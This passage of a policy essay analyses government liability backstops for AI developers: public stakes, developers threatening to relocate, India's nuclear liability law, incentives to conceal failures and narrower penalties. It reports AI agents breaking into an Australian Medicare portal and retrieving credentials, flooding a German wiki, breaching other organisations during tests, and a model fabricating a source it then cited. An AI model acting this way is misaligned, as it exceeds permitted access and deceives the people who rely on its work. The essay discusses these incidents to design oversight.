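The state could prevent some of this by continuing to cover the developers that had followed the rules. Keeping them insured would make it easier to exclude the offender, which could make the threat of exclusion more believable.

### A public stake in OpenAI

Altman reportedly first proposed a government stake in OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI and the Trump administration had been negotiating for more than a year when The Decoder published *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. OpenAI could give shares to a public fund that would pay American citizens. Trump said the public could "essentially become a partner", but the two sides had not set any terms. His remarks surprised some AI companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies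 with government equity talk*.

Senator Bernie Sanders went much further, proposing that the largest AI companies pay a one-time tax of 50 percent in shares and that the government receive voting rights and seats on their boards. Ma (2026) reported in Fortune in June that Sacks, by then out of office, opposed the plan, while Trump hinted that he liked the idea of public stakes. The idea was still under discussion in November, when Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, objected that it would concentrate even more power in Washington.

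The Decoder's objection most relevant to exclusion is that a government with a stake in a company has its own reason to rescue it. At a valuation of $850 billion, a 10 percent public stake in OpenAI would be worth $85 billion. A penalty that halved OpenAI's value would cost the public fund $42.5 billion, and citizens who received payments from the fund might well complain.

Public ownership of shares in a developer could greatly weaken deterrence. The smaller developer in the worked example followed the rules because the state would exclude it whenever F was 150 or less. Suppose exclusion also reduced the value of the public's shares by 60, and officials treated that as an extra cost. They would then exclude the developer only when F was 90 or less, and the chance of exclusion would fall from 50 percent to 30 percent, just below the one third needed to deter it from breaking the rules.

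Public ownership affects a government's willingness to exclude the developer because ministers have to explain a loss in the public accounts, and seldom have to explain one suffered by private investors. One reply is that ownership should make no difference, since exclusion destroys the same amount of value whoever holds the shares, and a government that cares about everyone's losses should already have counted it. That is correct as economics, but most governments are less impartial than this.

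Supporters of a stake could also argue that the government would rescue a dominant developer anyway, so the public might as well own some of it and share the profits. The AIG rescue, which ended in a gain for taxpayers, gives this argument some support. If the chance of exclusion is already close to zero, a public stake can hardly lower it. A stake would do more damage with a medium-sized developer, which the government might otherwise be willing to exclude. The government also took its AIG shares as part of the terms of a rescue, which reduced what the owners stood to gain from failing. Shares a company offers while it is healthy impose no such penalty for later misconduct, and The Decoder suggests they could give OpenAI political protection against regulation.

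Spreading the fund's money across several developers would reduce the conflict. Sanders's tax would spread it this way because it would apply to all the largest AI companies. In the example, if the fund lost 60 on the excluded developer but gained 40 as customers moved to its rivals, the net loss would be 20. The state would exclude the developer whenever F was 130 or less, which would happen about 43 percent of the time, and the developer would comply. But a fund that owned shares in every large developer would lose on all of them if the industry collapsed, which would make a sector-wide bailout more tempting.

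Board seats could help the government discover unsafe conduct before a disaster. They would also make that conduct harder to punish, since a developer could point out that the government's own directors had known of the decision or approved it. Rockwell made a similar complaint about the Department of Energy at Rocky Flats. A fund without voting rights, run separately from the agency that decides on exclusion, would avoid this problem. But the president and Congress would still know how much the public stood to lose, and they could overrule the agency.

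## Whether an excluded developer would move abroad

A government that owns no shares in a dominant developer may still hesitate to exclude it because it fears the developer will leave the country. Leaving could mean changing its legal seat, moving its computing and staff, no longer offering its products in the country, or asking another state for the cover it has lost.

### What each move would gain

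An excluded developer would gain very little by moving its legal seat abroad if it kept selling in the country that excluded it. Courts can usually hear claims over harm done in their own country, wherever the responsible company is registered. They can also enforce a judgment against its bank accounts and other property there. The developer would still owe victims whatever the backstop no longer paid.

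Moving computing and staff abroad would help an excluded developer only if the safety rules depended on where it trained its models. Trout's proposed government indemnity would be compulsory for anyone training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. If a country applied such a rule only on its own territory, a developer could avoid it by training abroad and still sell the finished model at home. A rule covering every model sold in the country would prevent this.

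A developer could sharply reduce what it might owe in the excluding country by withdrawing its products, but it would lose its sales there. The developer in the earlier example owns $20 billion and could cause $100 billion of damage. It can't lose more than it owns, so if the chance of disaster is 3 percent a year, its expected loss without cover is $600 million a year. If it earns more than that in the country, it would do better to stay and operate uninsured. If the law barred it from operating uninsured, it would have to stop selling anyway, so threatening to withdraw would give it no extra leverage.

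Withdrawal would not fully protect the country either. Someone abroad could use the developer's model to make a pathogen that spread into the country, and the victims would have claims against a company with few assets that their courts could reach.

Another state could replace the cover an excluded developer had lost. After the 2012 sanctions on insurance for Iranian oil tankers, Japan's government guaranteed cover for tankers bringing that oil to Japan because the country wanted the oil. A state that depended on an excluded developer might likewise cover harm on its own territory. It would have much less reason to pay victims in the country that had excluded the developer, and that country could refuse to recognize a foreign guarantee as insurance.

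### India's nuclear liability law

For 15 years India exposed foreign reactor suppliers to more liability than they faced in most other countries. The main international conventions make a nuclear plant's operator solely liable for an accident, up to a cap, so victims have no claim against the reactor's supplier. India's Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010 also held the operator liable, but let it recover the compensation from a supplier whose defective equipment had caused the accident. Foreign suppliers considered this risk commercially unviable, according to CSIS's *Back in Play*.

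Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* describes the suppliers' exposure as open-ended and a key reason for foreign reactor companies' reluctance to enter the market. An operator could pass on only what it had paid, and the 2010 law capped its liability at 15 billion rupees, or about $180 million at the exchange rate CSIS uses. But the law also allowed negligence claims against operators in the ordinary courts, according to the Indian news site The Wire.

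American suppliers stayed out of India, even though a 2008 agreement between the two governments allowed nuclear trade. In 2015 the Obama administration tried to address suppliers' liability with an insurance pool, but companies objected to the cost and to the liability that remained. Japan signed its own nuclear agreement with India in 2016. On 13 November 2026, Jiji Press' *Little Progress Seen in Japan's Nuclear Plant Exports to India* reported that exports had made no concrete progress and named India's liability law as one cause.

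Rosatom, Russia's state-owned nuclear company, kept building reactors in India. It says it is the only foreign company constructing a nuclear power plant there, according to Indian Defense News' *India’s Nuclear Surge* (2026). Two of its reactors at Kudankulam, in Tamil Nadu, joined the grid in 2013 and 2016, and four more are under way. Work on the first two began in 2002, so only the later four show that a supplier was willing to build under the 2010 law.

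State ownership may explain part of the difference, since a government can absorb losses that would ruin a private company. It can't be the whole explanation, because the French government owns Électricité de France (EDF), whose planned 9,900-megawatt plant at Jaitapur has stalled for years. EDF never abandoned the project. The Indian Express' *SHANTI Act push* identifies the high expected price of the plant's electricity as a key hurdle.

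Price was also a wider problem. CSIS cites an official estimate of more than 6 rupees per kilowatt-hour for nuclear power, compared with 3.1 to 3.5 rupees in recent Indian auctions for solar power with storage. Ownership rules were another barrier, because until the recent reform only two government-owned companies could own and operate nuclear plants, and foreigners could not invest in them directly, according to World Nuclear News' *India's Lok Sabha passes SHANTI atomic energy bill*.

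### What the law of December 2025 changed

Parliament replaced the 2010 law in December 2025, passing the new bill within days of its introduction. Under the Ministry of Law and Justice's *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Act* (2025), known as the SHANTI Act, an operator can no longer recover money from a supplier just because equipment was defective. Either a written contract must provide for recovery, or someone must have intended to cause the damage.

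The Act keeps the operator liable even when it is not at fault and makes the central government liable for damage above the operator's cap. The cap now ranges from 100 crore to 3,000 crore rupees, depending on the plant's size, so the largest plants face twice the old limit (Toppo, 2025, *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill*). CSIS warns that even the highest cap, about $360 million, may not cover a catastrophe. India has therefore given up a possible source of compensation while leaving the state to pay the largest losses.

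India probably had other reasons for the change besides the suppliers' absence. It wants to expand its nuclear capacity more than tenfold by 2047. South First, an Indian news site, notes in an article critical of the law that the law came during difficult trade talks in which the Trump administration was demanding more business for American companies. If that pressure mattered, the suppliers had a powerful government's help as well as the option of staying away.

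It is too early to tell whether removing the liability will bring in the suppliers. The government published draft rules only in August 2026. In late October, the law firm King, Stubb & Kasiva wrote in *Small Modular Reactors In India* (2026) that projects still depended on those rules and on when parts of the Act take effect. The lack of Japanese orders by November is therefore only weak evidence that liability never mattered much.

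### How far reactors resemble AI models

A dominant AI developer would be less likely to leave a country that excluded it than reactor suppliers were to stay out of India. The suppliers mostly decided not to enter a market, whereas the developer would have to abandon existing customers. India's 2010 law also exposed every supplier to the same liability. If a state excluded only one developer and that developer left, it would lose its customers to rivals that still had cover.

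But an AI developer's departure could hurt a country more. India could build reactors of its own design and buy others from Russia, so it could wait 15 years. In the worked example's terms, its refusal to give suppliers what they wanted had a low F. An excluded AI developer's customers might have only months to switch.

A reactor also stays where it is when its operator leaves. If India cancels an operator's licence, the SHANTI Act requires the government to take control of the plant and keep it running. A government could similarly seize an AI developer's computers, but the company might hold copies of its models abroad, and its researchers could resign.

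The closest parallel to India's law would be a rule that made chipmakers and cloud companies pay for an excluded developer's disaster. Trout wants developers' liability to be exclusive, as an operator's is under the nuclear conventions, partly to reduce litigation and keep premiums down. Without exclusive liability, a cloud company might refuse to serve a developer that had lost its public cover. Such a refusal would make exclusion harsher, but it could also cut off customers the state wanted to protect.

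### What AI companies have done

AI companies have withheld products from the European Union over its rules. Google released its chatbot Bard there in July 2023, about two months later than in most of the world, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised questions. In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold its next image-processing Llama models from the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable. Its main concern was also data protection law. Both companies kept their other services running in Europe. Neither had lost any insurance or public cover, so their decisions are better evidence of how companies respond to uncertain rules than of how they would respond to exclusion.

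Threatening to leave is easier than moving. Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI law then under negotiation. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave.

After Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, British officials sketched proposals for the company that ranged from a larger London office to listing its shares in both Britain and the United States, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, also invited the company to expand in the city. The proposals City AM describes would have given Anthropic a second base and access to British investors, but not liability cover.

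In April 2026 Anthropic had about 200 employees in Britain and was planning office space for 800 people in London. The National's *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute* (2026) describes the city as one of the company's most important hubs outside the United States. Anthropic was expanding rather than moving, since its headquarters remained in San Francisco, and its dispute with the Pentagon may not have caused the expansion. OpenAI, which had just won Pentagon work, had also promised to make London its largest research hub outside the United States. In June, Constantin's *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (2026) described American AI companies as taking record amounts of office space there.

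Computing is harder to move than staff. Most of the largest AI data centres are in the United States, and a developer would need land, electricity and chips to replace them. In October 2026 Anthropic was discussing a second computing deal, worth $45 billion, with the British company Nscale (Koopman, 2026, *Nscale eyes second $45bn deal with Anthropic after Microsoft setback*). A British supplier can run data centres abroad, so the talks alone don't mean that Anthropic is moving its computing to Britain. But the sum gives some idea of what a new base might cost. It is more than 800 times the £40 million that Britain planned to spend on a state-backed AI research lab.

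### The home government's power to block a move

The United States could also obstruct a move by an American developer. It already controlled exports of the advanced chips a developer would need for data centres abroad. A June 2026 order extended export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first major American use of such controls directly against AI models.

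The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). While the order was in force, Anthropic could not have given the models to a London office staffed by British engineers. The order did not affect Anthropic's other models, so it would not have prevented every kind of move.

Two months after its officials had tried to attract Anthropic, Britain could not secure continued access to the company's newest models. It asked Washington for an exemption from the ban on Anthropic's AI, but a source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of one (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). Another state's backstop would be worth less to a developer whose home government could stop it from using its best models there.

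When the Commerce Department lifted the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. According to *Anthropic Export Controls*, a report by The AZB, a smaller news outlet, the department reserved the right to restore the licensing requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments. That right gives the government some power to prevent a departure, though using it would harm foreign customers and might encourage other countries to build alternatives.

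A state that hosts few frontier developers has no comparable power over where they keep their models. It can still set conditions for selling in its market. The pressure this creates depends on how much a developer earns there, so a state with a large market can demand more.

### When an empty threat works

A developer's threat to leave can make a state less willing to exclude it, even if the developer never intends to go. Suppose officials in the worked example think there is a 30 percent chance that an excluded developer's staff and models would end up with a foreign company, at an extra cost to the public of 200. This adds 60 to the expected cost of exclusion, as much as the public stake added in the earlier example. There, the smaller developer's chance of exclusion fell from 50 to 30 percent, which was too low to deter it. The developer would therefore break the rules without moving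 abroad.

A developer's threat to move abroad works because officials can't be sure it is a bluff. An invitation from another government makes the threat more believable, whatever the developer plans. Officials could test it by asking whether the company has leased data centres abroad, secured chips for them and found researchers willing to move. They could also estimate what the company would lose by leaving. A developer that earned most of its revenue in the excluding country would have little to gain from withdrawing its products, though it might still move some research.

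Legislators don't always find out whether a threat is real before they act. The US Senate softened its fines for nuclear contractors after they threatened to stop work, and the Swiss upper house slightly softened the capital rule for UBS, which has hinted that it might move abroad. Other arguments also influenced both decisions, so the effect of the threats is unclear.

### Agreement between states

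If several states set common conditions for cover and recognised one another's exclusions, a developer that broke the rules would gain less by moving from one to another. In the example, an agreement that reduced the chance of a damaging move from 30 to 10 percent would lower the move's expected cost from 60 to 20. That would raise the chance of exclusion to about 43 percent, enough to make the developer comply.

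Under its draft nuclear rules, India would license a foreign reactor design only if the regulator in the design's country of origin had already approved it, according to World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules*. A supplier whose design was refused at home could therefore not build it in India. A state could similarly refuse to cover an AI model that had failed a safety audit in its developer's home country.

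An agreement would matter most among states with large markets, advanced chips or enough computing power to train frontier models, so it would not need to include every country. But a developer could still threaten to move to a state outside the agreement, and a member might be reluctant to enforce the rules against a developer that employed thousands of its citizens. The same problem of time inconsistency would then remain, except that several governments, rather than one, would be tempted to break the promise to exclude.

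States would also disagree about which exclusions to recognize. Britain responded to the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic by inviting the company to expand, and would probably have resisted a duty to exclude the company as well. An agreement could require recognition only when an independent auditor had found a breach of the common safety rules. A government could then disregard an exclusion that arose from a contract dispute and still deny refuge to developers that had behaved dangerously.

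## Whether the threat of exclusion would make developers hide failures

A developer can avoid exclusion without moving abroad if the state never learns that it broke the rules. Often only the developer knows what its models did during a test, so a backstop would depend heavily on developers reporting their own failures, but the threat of exclusion gives them a reason not to.

### When honesty costs more than concealment

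Suppose a developer discovers that it has breached a safety condition. If it admits the breach, it loses cover worth 100. If it hides the breach, there is a 30 percent chance that the state finds out. The developer then loses the same 100 and also pays a penalty, P, for concealment. It admits the breach only if

100 ≤ 0.3 × (100 + P),

so P must be at least about 233. With no penalty, hiding the breach costs an average of 30 and admitting it costs 100.

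If admission costs only 20, because the state responds with something milder than exclusion, the developer admits the breach even when P is zero. The chance of discovery matters just as much:

| Chance that the state finds out | Penalty needed if admission costs 100 | Penalty needed if admission costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 100 |
| 30% | 233 | None |
| 50% | 100 | None |
| 80% | 25 | None |

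The developer may be unable to pay a penalty of 900. If the state enforced exclusion only half the time, the 233 would fall to about 117, so a less credible threat would also discourage honesty less.

If developers lost less by admitting breaches, the state would hear about more breaches in time to correct them, but developers would also commit more of them. When a developer would lose 100 by admitting a breach and there is no penalty for concealment, it hides the breach and expects to lose 30. When it would lose 20 by admitting the breach, it admits it. A breach that saved it 25 would therefore be worth committing only in the second case.

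The example assumes that the developer knows what happened. If the penalty applied only to companies that knowingly hid a breach, a developer could avoid the penalty by not investigating. The law would therefore have to require developers to look for failures and keep records of what they find.

### What lawyers do after a data breach

Companies that suffer a data breach have a similar reason to avoid keeping written records of their mistakes, because customers who sue can use those records as evidence. American law keeps confidential some communications with lawyers and some material prepared for expected lawsuits, so companies often have a lawyer hire and supervise the technical investigators.

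Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods studied the effects of this arrangement in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) through 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others between 2020 and 2022. They took notes because recording made participants uncomfortable, and later asked participants to check a summary of the findings.

In one interview study of cyberattack investigations, none of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in less than 5 percent of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". Lawyers who did want a report often edited it heavily. One former investigator spent two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want the report to say that a server was vulnerable. One lawyer kept recommendations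 out of reports because a client that followed only three of nine might look negligent after the next attack.

Several lawyers linked the lack of reports to a 2020 court decision involving the bank Capital One, which made them doubt they could keep such reports confidential. One said about 75 percent of their cases had produced a written report before the decision, and at most 25 percent did afterwards. This is what the example predicts when honesty becomes riskier.

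Lawyers were more willing to request a written report when the company's security had been good, so the worst failures could be the least documented. Investigators said that without a report, technical staff struggled to persuade managers to pay for improvements. Many lawyers thought spoken advice was enough, though several disagreed.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common these practices are or what causes them. They also mention a more cynical explanation, that confidentiality helps lawyers stay in charge of the response. The companies also feared lawsuits, not the loss of their insurance. The study is still good evidence that people who expect a document to be used against their client will try not to create it.

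One way to discourage developers from hiding failures is to make evidence of carelessness less damaging to them. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, recommends disclosure rules and repeats his call for no-fault liability, under which victims would not have to prove negligence. But if a state excluded developers for breaking safety rules, evidence of carelessness would again count against them, even under no-fault liability.

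Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping investigators' work confidential whether or not a lawyer hired them, but requiring companies to disclose specific technical evidence about the attack. A backstop agency could similarly demand the facts of an incident but leave the developer's analysis of its own mistakes confidential. That confidentiality would achieve little if the agency could still use the analysis to justify exclusion.

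### Protecting people who report mistakes

American aviation offers more protection to people who report problems. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports and has no power to punish anyone. The Federal Aviation Administration, which does have that power, generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

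Trout and colleagues recommend a voluntary, anonymous database of AI incidents along these lines, with compulsory disclosure of severe ones. Under the waiver in the example, a developer would lose nothing by admitting an honest mistake but could still be excluded for a deliberate breach.

The aviation system has limits that would matter more for AI. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't show how often something goes wrong. Anonymity would be hard to preserve with so few frontier developers, since a description of the model could reveal who built it. A pilot who reports a mistake helps protect their own licence, but an AI engineer who reports one could cause their employer to lose its cover. If the waiver included disasters, a developer could keep its cover after one by reporting it.

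### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's handling of an incident in Australia shows how long a state can remain unaware of a developer's failure. On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicines. It broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

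OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing old tests after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, according to a timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* that is based on government documents. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. It took about eight weeks to find the breach and another four to report it.

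OpenAI sent the email to an address for security tips from the public, and agency staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it was sent.

OpenAI has given several reasons for its delay. It had wanted to send the agencies a detailed report after finishing its investigation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI se disculpó con Australia por el acceso no autorizado* (2026). Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts. He also said that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI had already apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

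None of these explanations involves fear of punishment, and OpenAI had no public cover to lose, so the delay is not evidence that a threat of exclusion would make developers hide failures. But the case suggests that the chance of discovery can be very low. Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

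OpenAI's first account was also inaccurate, despite the delay. In its email of 10 September, the company said it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reported that OpenAI's apology on 28 September said the model had retrieved credentials. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that Kwon told the inquiry OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". A backstop could encourage early reports by letting developers correct them and not treating honest errors as concealment.

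Governments may also want to control when the public hears about a failure. The documents show that Services Australia's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without the agency's consent. A state that depended on a dominant developer might have more reason to keep the developer's failures quiet.

### Incidents that outsiders found

Outsiders uncovered another episode before OpenAI disclosed it. The company's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's edit history.

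The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew about the episode and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI said it withheld the episode because the posts did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. A spokesperson denied that the company's lawyers had discouraged an investigation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

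Whatever the reason, OpenAI could decide for itself how to classify this incident. Under a backstop, a developer would have much more at stake in that decision. If the law required reports only of "security incidents", the developer would be tempted to classify doubtful cases as something else, so the law would need to require reports of specific observable events, such as a model entering a system without permission.

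On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which defines misalignment as behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing slightly more investigation within 12. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that it set no fixed deadline for complex cases, including those where OpenAI may need to notify another organisation. Kwon later said that OpenAI would notify affected organisations even before it fully understood an incident. The company told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours.

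OpenAI also released six earlier cases with the framework. In one, from October 2025, a model could not find the information it needed, so it uploaded a file to the internet and cited that file as its source. Outsiders might never have noticed some of these cases. Publishing them is consistent with the scenario in the example where a developer loses little by admitting a failure, since OpenAI risked embarrassment but not the loss of public cover.

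On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Its head of safeguards told the Australian inquiry that the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for breaches of Australian government websites and found none. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all disclosed incidents months after they happened. Such a delay can mean that a company was slow to notice a failure, slow to report it, or both. Judging which company was more open would require knowing when each learned of its incidents.

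### What reporting laws and inspectors could detect

Legal deadlines for reporting incidents to the authorities matter only once a developer knows about an incident. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. Its code of practice, which companies can sign to help show compliance, allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to people's health or property. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days for critical safety incidents and 24 hours for an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit.

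OpenAI would have missed all of these deadlines with its four-week delay if the laws had applied. But California's definition focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it would probably not cover a breach of a statistics portal. The deadlines also would not have shortened the eight weeks OpenAI took to notice the breach. Australia is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI supports.

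The California law also protects whistleblowers. This could make discovery considerably more likely, because employees may know about a failure that left no trace outside the company.

Outside auditors could check whether a developer searches for failures properly, but they would struggle to repeat the search. OpenAI's review of past incidents covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 specialised chips and costs more than $500,000 a day. An auditor could instead insert a few known violations into a sample of records and see whether the developer's review found them. This would test the search at reasonable cost, but it would not reveal anything the developer had not recorded. Ohio's pending bill would also penalise concealment by removing a company's legal protection if it misled its auditor.

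Evaluators working inside a company could watch tests as they happened and talk to the staff running them. Dario Amodei proposed such evaluators in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to admitting them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would too. If the evaluators raised the chance of discovery from 30 to 80 percent, the penalty needed in the example would fall from 233 to 25.

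These commitments are voluntary, so a company could restrict what the evaluators saw or ask them to leave. A legal right of access would prevent that, but staff might still stop speaking freely if an evaluator's report could lead to the company losing its cover. The evaluators would probably learn more if they could discuss minor problems in confidence and had to report only serious breaches to the backstop agency.

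### Whether exclusion would end inspections

Exclusion could also end the inspections that had uncovered the breach. Trout lists refusing to insure a firm as one way insurers encourage care, but an insurer that refuses to cover a developer loses its contractual right to inspect. Cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously, and Trout and colleagues suggest that AI insurers require a detailed technical report before paying a large claim. An excluded developer would have no reason to supply that report because it could not make a claim.

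If the state could inspect developers only as a condition of cover, excluding a developer would end those inspections just when the state had most reason to be concerned about it. A rule against operating uninsured might not solve this. Some large companies insure themselves through subsidiaries, which Trout considers too dependent on their parent companies to act as a real check. Unless the law prohibited this, an excluded developer with enough money could meet the insurance requirement by setting up its own subsidiary, without any outside inspection.

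Nuclear power avoids this problem because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects plants under its own legal authority, in addition to the insurers' inspections. The EU's and California's reporting rules also apply whether or not a developer has insurance. An AI backstop could similarly make inspections compulsory for every frontier developer, covered or not, and charge excluded developers for theirs.

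An excluded developer might become more open about some failures, because it has already lost its cover. It would still have reason to hide failures that could delay its return to the backstop or help victims sue it. The agency could reduce the worry about a delayed return by counting self-reported failures less heavily than those inspectors found. BP accepted five years of annual audits to end its suspension, which suggests that a company will put up with close inspection if it expects to regain what it has lost. A developer with no prospect of returning would have little reason to cooperate, so the state would have to rely on its power to demand records and enter the developer's premises.

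## Narrower forms of exclusion that a state could carry out

Officials hesitate to remove all of a dominant developer's cover because doing so may hurt the public more than the developer. A narrower penalty would take less from the developer, but officials might be willing to impose it. In the earlier worked example, breaking the rules saved the developer 10 and created a 3 percent chance of disaster. If the state imposes a penalty of L with probability q after a disaster, the developer complies when

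0.03 × q × L ≥ 10,

so q × L must be at least 333. Exclusion would cost the larger developer 1,000, but the state would enforce it only a quarter of the time, and 250 is too little. A penalty half as large would work if the state imposed it two times in three. A penalty below 333 would fail even if it were certain.

A penalty can be much smaller if the state doesn't have to wait for a disaster to impose it. If inspectors had a 30 percent chance of finding the breach, a penalty of about 33 that was sure to follow detection would be enough.

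### Charging the developer without closing it

In the earlier example of a $100 billion disaster, the state could pay the victims and then claim $85 billion from the developer, but the claim would bankrupt it. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, suggests treating such payments as loans that the responsible firm repays over time. In his scheme the other developers are the lenders, but a state could also fill that role. Without interest, repaying $85 billion over 20 years would reduce the owners' profit by $4.25 billion a year, while victims would receive full payment and customers would keep the service.

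This design removes one reason for leniency, because victims no longer depend on the developer's survival. But a government could quietly postpone the repayments or forgive the debt, much as the Federal Reserve cut AIG's interest rate. The government would also have a financial interest in the developer's growth, as a shareholder would.

The state could instead raise an offender's deductible, the amount of any future loss it must bear before public cover begins. If the chance of disaster is 3 percent a year, raising the deductible from $1 billion to $15 billion adds $420 million a year to the developer's expected losses. A developer that owns $20 billion could pay this amount and survive, so the state could enforce it without incurring F, the cost of the developer's failure. Raising the deductible above $20 billion would add no deterrence.

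After a disaster, a developer short of cash might ask the state to cover part of its share. The state would be less tempted to agree if it had made the developer deposit the money in advance, because officials would then have to return money they already held rather than merely fail to collect it.

### Refusing cover for new models

Trout's proposed indemnity charges a fee for each training run, so a state could refuse to cover an offender's next model while still covering its older ones. If the law also barred the release of uninsured models, the developer couldn't release new models, but its customers could keep using the existing ones. The lead in AI passes from one developer to another about every seven weeks, so a six-month refusal could leave the developer well behind its competitors.

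The harm to the developer would grow over time, and customers could use that time to move elsewhere. F would therefore fall as the penalty became heavier. A sudden shutdown, by contrast, does the most damage on the first day.

If the state excluded only new models, the developer might try to keep its coverage by releasing a new model as an update to an old one. To prevent this, the law could treat any further training above a set amount of computing power as a new model, with an exception for security repairs. Officials might also grant a waiver if the new model had military value, as Anthropic's Mythos did. A harder problem arises when the new model is safer than the old one, because refusing to cover it would keep customers on the more dangerous model. Excluding only new models therefore works better against a developer whose testing has become careless than against one whose existing model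 is the danger.

### Bulb: keeping the service and removing the owners

In 2023 American regulators protected Silicon Valley Bank's customers but not its owners, who lost their money. Britain had earlier done something similar with the energy supplier Bulb, which shows how much such a procedure can cost.

British energy suppliers buy gas and electricity wholesale and sell them to households. The wholesale price of gas rose almost six-fold between February and December 2021, according to the National Audit Office's *The energy supplier market*. Between July 2021 and May 2022, 29 suppliers failed. In most cases the regulator, Ofgem, moved the failed supplier's customers to another supplier. Ofgem concluded that a different procedure would best protect the 1.5 million customers of Bulb, the largest supplier to fail.

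That procedure was special administration, which Parliament had legislated for in 2011. With the energy minister's consent, Ofgem applied to the High Court, which appointed three administrators on 24 November 2021. Their legal duty was to keep customers supplied at the lowest practicable cost until someone rescued the company or took over its business. A secured creditor put Bulb's parent company into administration the same day, so the owners lost control and ranked behind creditors for whatever remained.

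The consumer advice charity Citizens Advice told auditors that no customers had reported significant changes in service, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Bulb Energy* (2023).

Ending the administration was harder. The administrators' advisers approached 77 possible buyers and received one final bid, from a rival, Octopus Energy. Octopus paid £113 million for Bulb's customers and took them over in December 2022, after 13 months. It still needed public money, partly because its wholesale supplier, Shell, required security. The National Audit Office reported this forecast of the gross public cost:

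| Public funding for Bulb | Billions of pounds |
|---|---|
| Running Bulb in administration | 1.09 |
| Cash and a loan for the transfer to Octopus | 1.22 |
| Wholesale energy after the transfer, to March 2023 | 0.71 |
| **Total** | **3.02** |

Octopus agreed to keep the business separate from the rest of its group, and could not take dividends, management fees or loans from it until Octopus had repaid the state. The government could also recover any shortfall through energy suppliers, and so from households. But Meg Hillier, who chaired Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, warned that recovery "hangs on the commercial success of one company", Power Technology reported.

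The public recovered almost all of the money. In 2024 the energy department's top official put the recovery at "approximately 99% plus", according to Utility Week. About £6.1 million of other costs remained outstanding, though he said the final shortfall would not be known until the administration ended in 2025. Octopus said it made its last payment in September 2024. In its accounts, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ, 2025) valued the Bulb asset at £2.8 billion in March 2024 and at nothing a year later.

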